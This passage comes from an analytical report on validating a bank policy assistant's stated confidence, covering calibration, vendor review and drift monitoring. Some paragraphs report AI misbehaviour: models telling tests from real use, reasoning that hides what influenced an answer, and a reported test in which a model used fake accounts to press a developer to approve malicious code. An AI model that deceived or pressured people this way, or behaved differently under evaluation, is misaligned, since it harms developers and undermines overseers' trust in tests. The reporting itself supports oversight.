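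Officers ask the assistant two kinds of question. A look-up question has its answer in one passage of the manual, such as the trading history a self-employed applicant must show. An interpretation question requires judgment about how several rules apply to an unusual case. Among answers given at 90% confidence, the assistant is right on 97% of look-up questions and 70% of interpretation questions. If $w$ is the share of look-up questions, its accuracy at that confidence level is

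$$0.97w + 0.70(1-w) = 0.70 + 0.27w.$$

| Look-up / interpretation | Accuracy at 90% confidence | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 90% | 98 |
| 40% / 60% | 81% | 192 |

With the first mix, the assistant looks almost perfectly calibrated. The second mix could arise within a few months if officers learn the common rules and consult the assistant only about difficult cases. In a back-test of 250 answers, the expected number of errors would then rise from 24 (green zone) to 48 (red zone). A validator who inspected the model would find nothing new, because the model would not have changed. The bank could replace it with a better model, one that is right on 98% of look-up questions and 75% of interpretation questions, and accuracy would still fall from 90% to 84%.

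The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, examined 12 models on four benchmarks. In many cases, a model was overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others, and the two errors partly cancelled in the overall figure. In other cases, the error was much the same across all kinds of question, so a bank has to check whether its own assistant has this problem.

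### Calibration on a new task

The second premise would matter less if calibration measured on one task carried over to others. A bank could then rely on a vendor's published figure or reuse a correction that another department fitted.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 language models acting as graders. Each grader stated the probability that another model's answer was right, for 40 questions in each of eight areas, including mathematics, summarising and programming. They then fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another, for 1,176 such transfers. The main results come from 448 of these, with eight small graders. A transfer counts as harmful if the corrected Brier score was worse than the uncorrected one.

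| Correction | Average ECE in the new area | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | – |
| Logistic, fitted in another area | 0.37 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in another area | 0.28 | 13% |
| Logistic, fitted on 16 answers from the new area | 0.26 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the new area | 0.25 | 9% |

The logistic correction has the same form as the policy assistant's recalibration layer. When fitted on answers from another area, it barely reduced the average error and made things worse in a third of cases. The same formula did much better when fitted on only 16 marked answers from the right area, so small samples do not explain the poor result. Temperature scaling transferred better between areas, probably because it mostly lowers confidence on all answers, and these graders were overconfident almost everywhere.

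Better models gained less from a correction taken from another area. With four somewhat larger graders, the logistic correction did harm in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model in the study, it worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 marked answers from the new area improved the score by the same amount. When a model's raw confidence is already fairly good, a correction meant for another area can make it worse by a larger amount.

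A correction borrowed from other areas can also make a review threshold less reliable. Afrin and Shihab fitted the logistic correction on seven areas together and used it in the eighth, accepting answers with at least 50% confidence. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose by more than 40%. At the bank, such a mistake would send the specialist many answers that did not need checking.

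These results come from test sets of only 24 questions per area, so the individual ECE figures are noisy and somewhat too high. The areas also differ more than a mortgage manual differs from a small-business one. None was finance, so a bank would have to run the same comparison between its own departments.

Looking at the new questions without marking the answers is not enough to correct a model's confidence on a new task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical tasks in which every answer has the same raw confidence, but 25% of the answers are right in one task and 75% in the other. The unmarked data are identical, so any method has to give both tasks the same corrected confidence. The best choice is 50%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points in both. To avoid this error, a bank has to mark some answers or assume that the new task resembles the old one.

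Other methods also seem to depend on how closely new questions resemble the training questions. Damani and colleagues' training improved calibration much less on unfamiliar questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though clear errors remained. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes worked across datasets that required similar reasoning but gave inconsistent results when moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

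Two studies are more encouraging. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separate companion model, which learned to estimate confidence on mathematics, also worked on factual questions. It also transferred between versions of the main model from different stages of training, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.12, although larger changes could weaken its performance. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trained one correction on many tasks in which models sort text into categories, and applied it to new tasks and models. It attributes the result to the training tasks covering most of the patterns of over- and underconfidence that appeared in the new ones. Coverage improved substantially when training expanded from two models and five datasets to three models and ten datasets. This helps a bank with many similar tools, but the correction works because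 the new tasks resemble the old ones in the relevant way. The second premise therefore holds, except that the validator needs a representative sample of questions, or a good argument that the new tasks resemble the old ones, more than a full description of the population.

### Validating the use case

The third premise is true of a language model but much less true of the policy assistant. Its population is the questions that loan officers ask about one manual, and the bank can sample them. The main reply to the argument is therefore that the bank should validate the use case, including the instructions, the search tool and the users, rather than the model alone.

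Xiao (2026), in *The do-it-all machine*, surveyed 13 banks for the trade publication Risk.net and found that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate based on the level of risk. The article appeared four days before the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance, so most of these banks did not validate automatically even while that guidance was in force. The sample is small, and a bank without a default rule may still validate its riskiest uses.

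A later Risk.net article, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, reports that most banks had classified products such as Microsoft's Copilot as productivity tools, which let them skip validation. An unnamed head of AI at a large bank defended this by saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model" (a general model on which others build applications). Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk manager at Citi, agrees that such models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, but he wants banks to classify both the system and the applications built on it as models and validate them before deployment. He says he based this approach on real-time testing, but he has kept the results confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked.

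The two positions are closer than they sound. A bank can accept that Copilot as a whole has no meaningful calibration figure and still measure how often it is right when credit analysts use it to extract figures from company accounts. But the bank cannot treat approval of that one use as validation of the tool for all staff.

The most obvious difficulty with this approach is the number of applications. Auditing 250 answers takes a specialist about 42 hours. A bank with 300 applications would need 12,500 hours for one round, or about seven people working full time for a year. It can spend less time on immaterial uses and automate part of the work. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, from Risk.net's study of 44 banks, reports that almost a third have partly automated their generative AI tests. Few let a model grader sign off an application without human approval,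 which seems wise given how many wrong answers a grader can pass.

Users also ask questions outside the approved use. A loan application form has no field for a tax question, but the assistant accepts one and may answer it with 95% confidence. Sharma recommends a library of approved prompts, which would make the assistant more like an ordinary bank model with a fixed set of inputs but would remove much of the reason for having a language model. A filter that rejects off-topic questions is less restrictive, but it makes mistakes and needs testing. At a minimum, the bank has to know what people ask, but the Risk.net study found that a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models.

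Agents make the boundary of intended use harder to draw because they choose their own steps. If an agent that prepares loan files can query the policy assistant, it may send queries that no officer would, in a different style and in much larger numbers. The bank's audit of officers' questions would not cover these queries. The bank therefore has reason to record which systems and people may use the assistant, and to treat access by an agent as a new use. It also has to validate the agent's finished loan files.

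### Calibration within groups

A bank can also make its figures less dependent on the mix of questions. Ordinary calibration only has to hold on average over all questions. Multicalibration has to hold within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. For every confidence level $p$ and every group $g$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{question in } g) = p.$$

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to explain why multicalibration is needed. A model could be underconfident on questions about US state capitals and overconfident on questions about academic citations for mathematical theorems, yet be perfectly calibrated overall.

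For the policy assistant, the correction changes a raw confidence of 90% to 97% for look-up questions and 70% for interpretation questions. If 40% of questions are look-up and 60% are interpretation, the average corrected confidence is 81%, which matches the accuracy. The two would also match for any other mix, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same, so the bank no longer has to predict what officers will ask. Accuracy on interpretation questions is exactly at the 70% review threshold, so a small decline would be a reason to send all of those answers to the specialist.

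A lender knows from the application form which borrowers are self-employed, but nobody labels an officer's question as look-up or interpretation, so those groups have to be constructed. Detommaso and colleagues do this either by clustering questions with similar meanings or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Their basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, shifts the confidence there by the average gap, and repeats until all the remaining errors are small. They warn that it can overfit because some combinations contain very few marked answers.

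Similar methods exist for the answer sets of conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides exact coverage for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) addresses the situation in the example, where the shares of the groups change but the questions within each group do not. It proves that coverage still holds if the bank reweights its marked answers to match the new shares.

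Dividing answers into more groups requires more marking. In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per group, so halving it takes four times as many marked answers in each group. With two kinds of question, three confidence levels and 250 answers for each combination, the bank needs 1,500 marked answers, which take a specialist 250 hours. If it also separates ten loan products, it needs 15,000 answers and 2,500 hours.

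The bank may also have chosen the wrong groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a method that needs no list of groups and instead searches the marked answers for regions where confidence is too high or too low. Correcting those regions helped most when errors varied widely between kinds of question, and in those cases it worked better than temperature scaling. But this method, too, can only find a problem that appears in enough marked answers.

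### Why no method can cover every question

Even within a group, the figure is an average. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical questions, across which multicalibration makes confidence trustworthy on average. An officer with an unusual application would prefer a guarantee for the particular question it raises.

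Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why a guarantee for each individual is out of reach. In their example, a doctor tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, as a range that should be right 95% of the time. If the ranges are right 95% of the time only on average across patients, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. A guarantee for each patient would prevent this, but earlier researchers had proved that it requires ranges of infinite average length if the method makes no assumptions about the data and exact cases do not recur.

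If an officer asks about a dairy farm owned by two brothers, one of whom lives abroad, the bank has probably never marked an answer to that question. Its evidence comes from other questions and doesn't rule out that the assistant always gets this one wrong. A method that assumes nothing has to allow for that possibility, and it can do so safely only by including practically every answer. The theorem concerns numerical predictions, but free-text questions raise the same problem because detailed ones rarely recur. If 200 officers ask an identical question, the bank can check the answer.

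Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell within one group of that size, they would affect only 0.5 / 10 = 5% of it. They proved that no method can do much better, so the ranges have to be very wide. "Every possible group" includes groups that nobody could identify in advance, such as one made up largely of the cases the method gets wrong.

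Given this result, a bank can either name a limited number of groups beforehand, for which useful guarantees are possible, or make an assumption about its data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that gets closer to individual guarantees by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions. Banks ordinarily assume that similar cases behave similarly. A lender does this whenever it gives two borrowers in the same grade the same default probability, and nobody expects it to prove the assumption for each borrower. The assumption is riskier for a language model, because questions that look alike to a person can differ in ways that affect the model's answer, such as whether the search tool finds the right passage.

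### How narrow the use has to be

The banking practice can work for the policy assistant if the bank can list the main kinds of question, grade enough answers of each kind, and block other questions or send them to a person. Questions of the same kind can vary in difficulty, as long as the differences are too small to change what the bank does with an answer.

The bank can test this with the marks it already has. In an audit of 250 independent answers given at 90% confidence, with a 75/25 mix, the 27-point gap between 97% and 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so it would stand out clearly if the specialist recorded the kind of question with each mark. The bank could then split the interpretation questions by loan product, or by whatever else the specialist suspects matters, and stop when a further split would not change the routing. It may miss moderate gaps in small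 groups, so it should mark more answers where an error would be serious.

By this standard, questions about one lending manual are probably narrow enough, if the bank treats look-up and interpretation questions separately. "Questions about bank policy" may be too broad, because it combines lending with staff expenses and data protection, each with its own documents and specialists. A general assistant for all staff is far too broad. It can still be useful for drafting and summarising, but the bank has no basis for showing a percentage next to its answers.

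## Conceptual soundness, opacity and outside review

An audit shows how often the policy assistant has been right on each kind of question, but it doesn't show why. When a bank reviews the conceptual soundness of older models, it also looks for the reasons.

### What a validator checks

Suppose a bank estimates the default probability $p$ of a small business with this formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -5 + 2D - 0.1Y + 0.9M.$$

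Here $D$ is debt divided by annual income, $Y$ is years of trading and $M$ is the number of payments missed in the past year. A business with debts equal to its income, five years of trading and no missed payments gets 2.9%. One missed payment raises that to 6.9%.

A validator asks why the developers chose these variables, whether each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, and whether the loan records cover the businesses the bank will lend to. The validator also checks the sign of each effect. If the 0.9 had come out as −0.9, missed payments would appear to make a borrower safer, and the validator would object even if the model had passed every back-test. This could happen if loan officers had approved applicants with missed payments only when they had some other strength, such as a wealthy guarantor, that the records leave out. The formula would predict well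 while officers kept choosing borrowers that way. It would fail once the bank used it to approve applicants automatically, and comparing its predictions with past outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

The same checks are much harder to apply to the assistant's stated 95%.

| Check | Default model | Assistant's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Three, each with a reason | No list; every token in the prompt can matter |
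| Assumptions | Written in the formula | No formula for the percentage |
| Data | The bank's own loan records | The vendor's training data, mostly undisclosed, and the bank's manual |
| Sign of each effect | Visible in the coefficients | Only testable by changing the input |
| Testing during development | On borrowers held back from the fit | The vendor's tests, on other tasks |

Variables and assumptions have no real counterpart in a language model, but the bank can still check the sign of an effect by changing what the assistant receives and seeing whether its confidence moves in the right direction. For example, the bank could ask 200 questions twice, removing the relevant passage from the search results the second time. Suppose accuracy falls from 88% to 30%, but average stated confidence falls only from 93% to 86%. Confidence has moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough,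 since the assistant is now overconfident by 56 percentage points. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers seems to have failed in much the same way.

*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* proposes similar measures, including how much the output varies when the prompt changes, how stable it is, and how well it agrees with human judgment. The first two would probably miss the repeated error, because the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time.

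The recalibration layer is easier to review. Its slope $b$ should be positive, so that higher raw confidence leads to higher corrected confidence, and it is 0.68. But the layer's only input is the raw confidence, so the validator still has to ask where that number comes from.

### Two kinds of opacity

A validator may be unable to find out how a language model arrives at its confidence, for two reasons. Sometimes nobody knows, including the people who built the model. At other times the vendor knows something useful, such as what the training data contained or whether training rewarded accurate confidence, but doesn't share it. Research could reduce the first problem, which a bank still faces if it builds its own model. A contract or a regulator could reduce the second.

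Some UK banks do not record opacity consistently, even though SS1/23 treats it as a source of risk. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describes firms whose inventories did not match their own policies, for example by listing AI models as low complexity when the policy set a minimum of medium.

### What researchers know about knowing and not knowing

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how they lead to its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, comes to answer or decline questions about people. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default and leads the model to decline. A second group becomes active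 when a name is familiar and suppresses the first.

Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball, but it declined to answer when they asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. They then artificially switched on the model's internal features for familiar names when asking about Batkin, and the model invented a sport for him. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect the answer.

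The same mechanism can produce false answers without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he had not written. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model did not know his papers. If so, the mechanism responds more to familiarity with the subject than to knowledge of the answer. The mechanism would then be a poor guide for the policy assistant, because trading history is a familiar subject in lending whether or not the search tool has found the right rule.

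Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found comparable features for athletes, films, cities and songs in Google's Gemma models. Features found in the base model also changed how often the chat version refused to answer, which suggests that post-training used a distinction already present after pre-training.

These findings fall far short of explaining how a model arrives at a stated confidence of 95%. They concern whether a model answers at all, mostly with short prompts, whereas the policy assistant reads several passages from a manual. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that probes carried over inconsistently between kinds of reasoning, so there may be no single internal measure of certainty.

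An assistant's explanation of why it is 95% sure may not describe how it arrived at that figure. Lindsey and colleagues asked their model to add 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached its answer of 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old, and the rates may be higher or lower for newer ones, but a bank shouldn't accept such explanations as evidence of conceptual soundness without testing them. A page reference is more useful,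 because the specialist can open the manual and check the rule, however the assistant arrived at it.

### Interpretability measures and benchmarking

In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and other US agencies accept that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than a theory. The guidance excludes language models, but a bank could apply the same idea to them.

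The usual interpretability measures divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Shapley values, for example, measure how much adding an input changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. In slides from two sessions on AI models with 21 firms in October 2025, the PRA (2025) warned that these measures are likely to mislead because they assume that inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data.

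In one comparison in the slides, the researchers knew each variable's true importance. Of 16 rankings from different combinations of model and measure, only five put the most important variable first. Two put a variable second when its true rank was 35th.

That research concerned models whose inputs are columns of numbers. The problem may well be worse for text, because words depend heavily on each other. If a tool deletes "self-employed" from a question to see how much it mattered, the remaining sentence may be one that no officer would write, and the model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

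Benchmarking avoids this because it compares only outputs. The bank could put each question to a second vendor's model and treat agreement as support. Suppose both models are right 85% of the time. If their errors were independent, and two wrong answers matched a third of the time, only about 1% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. But suppose the second model fails on 80% of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the figure Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. Then about 8% of the agreed answers would be wrong. That is better than the 15% error rate of one model alone, but too high for an officer to treat agreement as near-proof.

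A simpler benchmark may help more. The bank could fit a small formula that predicts whether an answer is right from a few observable variables, such as whether the retrieved passage concerns the type of applicant in the question, whether the question requires look-up or interpretation, and how often repeated answers agree. Each variable has a reason for being included and an expected sign, so a validator can review the formula like the default model above. The formula could also catch the repeated error if the search tool had returned a passage about the wrong type of applicant. If it separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the stated confidence does, the bank should probably show officers the formula's figure. The PRA made a related point about choosing models, that simpler techniques may be more appropriate where AI improves performance only a little.

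### Is understanding necessary?

People often trust a forecaster without knowing how she makes her forecasts. If a credit analyst has been right nine times in ten when she was 90% confident, over thousands of cases, a bank can rely on those judgments even if she can't explain her method. The agencies take a similar view of models that depend substantially on expert judgment, since they suggest quantitative outcomes analysis as a way to evaluate that judgment. On this view, a bank with enough graded answers from a language model can decide whether to rely on the model's confidence without knowing how the model produces it.

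This is mostly right for common questions, but a record includes few rare ones. If one type of question makes up 0.5% of the total, there is a 29% chance that an audit of 250 answers will not include any. Even 60 right answers in a row would be compatible with an error rate of 5%. A validator can use the default formula to calculate the chance of default for a business with six missed payments (87%, with the other figures unchanged) and judge whether that is sensible, even if the bank has never lent to such a business. A sensible formula can still be wrong outside its data, but a validator can only find out how the assistant handles a rare question by asking it and checking the answer.

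A record also loses value if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that the model can recognise tests, but not that it behaves differently when it does.

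Reviewers of safety tests take the possibility seriously. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that some of Anthropic's conclusions about sabotage by its models might be overconfident, and cited test recognition as one reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended investigating the problem more deeply. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that test recognition might be more common than the company believed.

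It is hard to tell whether a model behaves better because of better training or because it detects that it is being tested. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario, and in October 2026 the institute and Anthropic disagreed about which explanation was correct, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

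None of this evidence concerns stated confidence, and the policy assistant has no obvious reason to be better calibrated in a test. But the bank can easily remove the doubt for the assistant in use by auditing answers that officers have already received, because the prompts then can't contain any sign of which answers the specialist will mark. Auditing these answers also avoids a problem that the PRA raised at its roundtables, that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in messier conditions. Tests before first use have neither advantage, so a bank that can't explain the model should start with few users and have the specialist check most answers.

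### What vendors supply

In the 2026 guidance, the agencies apply their principles to vendor products, while recognising that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. Sound practice includes understanding the product's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and then comparing its outputs with outcomes. The bank should also document and justify any customisation. Its own staff or an outside party can validate the product.

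Language model vendors usually publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and tests. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an outside assessment by METR of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff (METR, 2026). It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the text of the assessment, and METR approved the final version.

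That is more information than many software vendors provide, but very little of it helps a validator judge a stated confidence of 95%. For that, a validator would want a calibration chart, like the ones OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, and an explanation of how the developer handled confidence during training. A chart based on exam questions would still not show whether the model's confidence is reliable when it answers questions about a lending manual.

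An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives the validator more to examine.

| What a validator would want | Rented model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A broad description at most | Usually also a broad description |
| Token probabilities | From some vendors | Yes |
| Activations, for a probe | Normally no | Yes |
| A version that stays the same | Depends on the vendor | Yes |
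| Training for better calibration | Depends on the vendor | Possible, with the skills and computers |

Open weights therefore reduce the opacity caused by vendor secrecy, except about the training data, but the model's mechanism remains as hard to explain. Access to the weights also doesn't guarantee a better uncertainty estimate, since Damani and colleagues' linear probe gave weak results. A bank with the staff to repeat their more successful Brier-penalty training has a good reason to consider an open model, but one that only wants to see token probabilities probably doesn't.

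The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has studied how financial firms could adapt the 2011 guidance and SS1/23 to generative AI. Iason's *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that relying on a vendor adds risks around availability, cost, unclear contracts and version tracking. The institute recommends assessing risk across the whole pipeline, including the search tool and documents, and extending the model inventory to cover it. It concludes that generative AI requires extending existing practice but no separate regulatory regime.

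Treating the pipeline as the unit makes conceptual soundness easier to assess, because the bank built much of the pipeline. A validator can check whether the manual is current, whether the search tool finds the right passage and whether the instructions cover what the model should do when the tool misses it. If the repeated error comes from a missed passage, this review can find the cause without knowing the model's internals. It may also reveal arbitrary choices, such as the number of passages the search tool returns, if a developer picked five because it seemed to work. According to Iason's *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), a second paper involving the institute lists reliance on heuristic design choices among the new ways generative AI can fail.

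The agencies advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because shared data or methods can make several models fail together. If 300 applications run on one vendor's model, a weakness in how that model states confidence could affect all of them, and a bank that approves each application separately might never notice the shared weakness.

### Can a bank challenge its vendor?

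Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed. A bank's validators meet some of these conditions better than others when they review a vendor's language model.

Bank validators have the statistical expertise that outcomes analysis requires and can call on people with the necessary knowledge of lending policy. Few are likely to have experience of interpretability research, and they could not use it without access to the model's activations. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) describes validating such tools at a bank with high-volume automated tests and review by subject experts. It acknowledges that independent verification for particular banking uses is limited.

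Independence is easier in one respect when validators review a vendor's model, because they did not build it and have no stake in the vendor. Pressure on them is more likely to come from colleagues who chose the product and promised savings from it. The agencies put more weight on the rigour of a review than on the reviewers' position in the organisation, which is reasonable as long as the reviewers can report unfavourable findings.

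Standing is the weakest condition. A validator who finds a fault in an in-house default model can have the developers rebuild it. The same validator can report a fault to a language model vendor but can't make the vendor retrain the model, although a very large customer may have some influence. Within the bank, however, a validator with proper authority can still effectively challenge how the model is used, by changing the instructions, raising the 70% threshold, removing the percentage from the screen or stopping the use.

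### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Specialist evaluators could supply the expertise and access that banks lack. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how far outside review of a vendor has progressed, but they concern catastrophic risk, so they are not evidence about the calibration of Anthropic's models.

In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR said the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In an updated review published in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make changes in the public version of the report. This resembles effective challenge inside a bank, where a reviewer finds weak evidence and the developer revises the documentation.

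*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the evidence behind it. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

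Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A bank validator would recognise this kind of finding, where the conclusion may be right but the tests could not have shown it to be wrong.

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. These requirements match two of the three conditions of effective challenge.

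METR published the results of a review with this greater access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers have to take much of the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed.

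Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, quoting its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

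The objection about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The objection about independence is weaker if it means that METR would hold back criticism, since METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. More independence would not solve the problem that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises. AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control.

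Calibration is a better subject for outside review in this respect. An evaluator can use known methods to test whether answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, as long as someone specifies the questions. The 2026 guidance allows outside parties to validate vendor products, so several banks could share the cost of an evaluator with access to token probabilities, activations and the vendor's training staff. The evaluator could test the model on a common set of lending questions and examine how training had affected its confidence. Each bank would still have to grade answers from its own assistant, because the shared evaluator would not have seen the bank's manual, search tool or officers' questions.

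## Ongoing monitoring and drift

Graded answers measure the assistant's performance only at the time it gave them. Banks use ongoing monitoring of their models to look for drift, meaning changes over time that alter a system's performance.

### Five causes of drift

In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies tie monitoring to changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance and market conditions. These are all changes around the model, which makes sense for a default formula that stays the same until the bank refits it. The policy assistant can also change while nobody at the bank is touching it. Its performance can drift for five reasons:

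- The questions change. Officers learn the common rules and start asking mainly about unusual cases.
- The facts change. The credit committee raises the trading history it requires from self-employed applicants to three years, but the manual gives two years for another month.
- The vendor's model changes. The vendor retires the version the bank tested, and the replacement states 95% more freely.
- The bank's instructions or documents change. An editor reorganises the manual, and the search tool starts returning the limited-company rule for self-employed applicants.
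- Users behave differently. Officers discover that rewording a question can lift the stated confidence above 70%, which saves them from waiting for the specialist.

*Model Risk Management for LLMs* (Gallagher and Kisiala, 2025) instead classifies drift by where it appears: data drift in the prompts, concept drift in the responses, and prediction drift in the relationship between the two. (Elsewhere, "concept drift" usually means that the correct answer to the same input has changed.) These categories help a bank decide what to measure, but they don't identify the cause. A sudden change in the responses could come from the vendor or from an edited manual, and the bank has to know which before it can fix the problem.

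### Thresholds and the population stability index

A bank usually picks a few figures to track, sets an acceptable range for each, and decides beforehand what to do when one leaves its range. The Federal Reserve mentions recalibration, redevelopment and overlays (adjustments on top of a model's output) as possible responses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) proposed, in a draft of the UK principles, that firms set a maximum tolerance for deviations from expected performance. A breach would lead to closer review, more frequent monitoring, and recalibration or redevelopment.

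When a confidence estimate gets worse, the right response depends on how. If answers given 90% confidence are now right 82% of the time but the AUROC is unchanged, the bank can refit the recalibration layer. If the AUROC has fallen, refitting would make the percentages accurate, but they would still separate right answers from wrong ones less well than before, so the bank has to look for the cause.

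Grading is slow, so lenders also track a model's inputs, which they can observe immediately. Credit scorers commonly use the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts cases into $B$ groups and compares each group's share now, $a_i$, with its share at validation, $e_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

The index is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they diverge. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little shift and a value above 0.25 means a significant shift that requires action. If the assistant's mix of look-up and interpretation questions moves from 75/25 to 40/60, the index is

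$$(0.40-0.75)\ln\frac{0.40}{0.75} + (0.60-0.25)\ln\frac{0.60}{0.25} = 0.220 + 0.306 \approx 0.53.$$

That is a clear alarm, and a justified one, because this change in the mix lowers accuracy at 90% confidence to 81%.

The cut-offs are less helpful for smaller shifts. A move from 75/25 to 62/38 gives an index of only 0.08, although wrong answers at that confidence level rise from 98 to 133 per 1,000. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks use the cut-offs without considering the cut-offs' error rates. Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026) warns that a quiet week can look like drift. When nothing has changed, the index averages about $(B-1)(1/N + 1/M)$, where $B$ is the number of categories and $N$ and $M$ are the two sample sizes. A department that sorts 100 questions a week into ten topics, and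 compares them with 1,000 earlier ones, would see an average index of 0.10 from chance alone.

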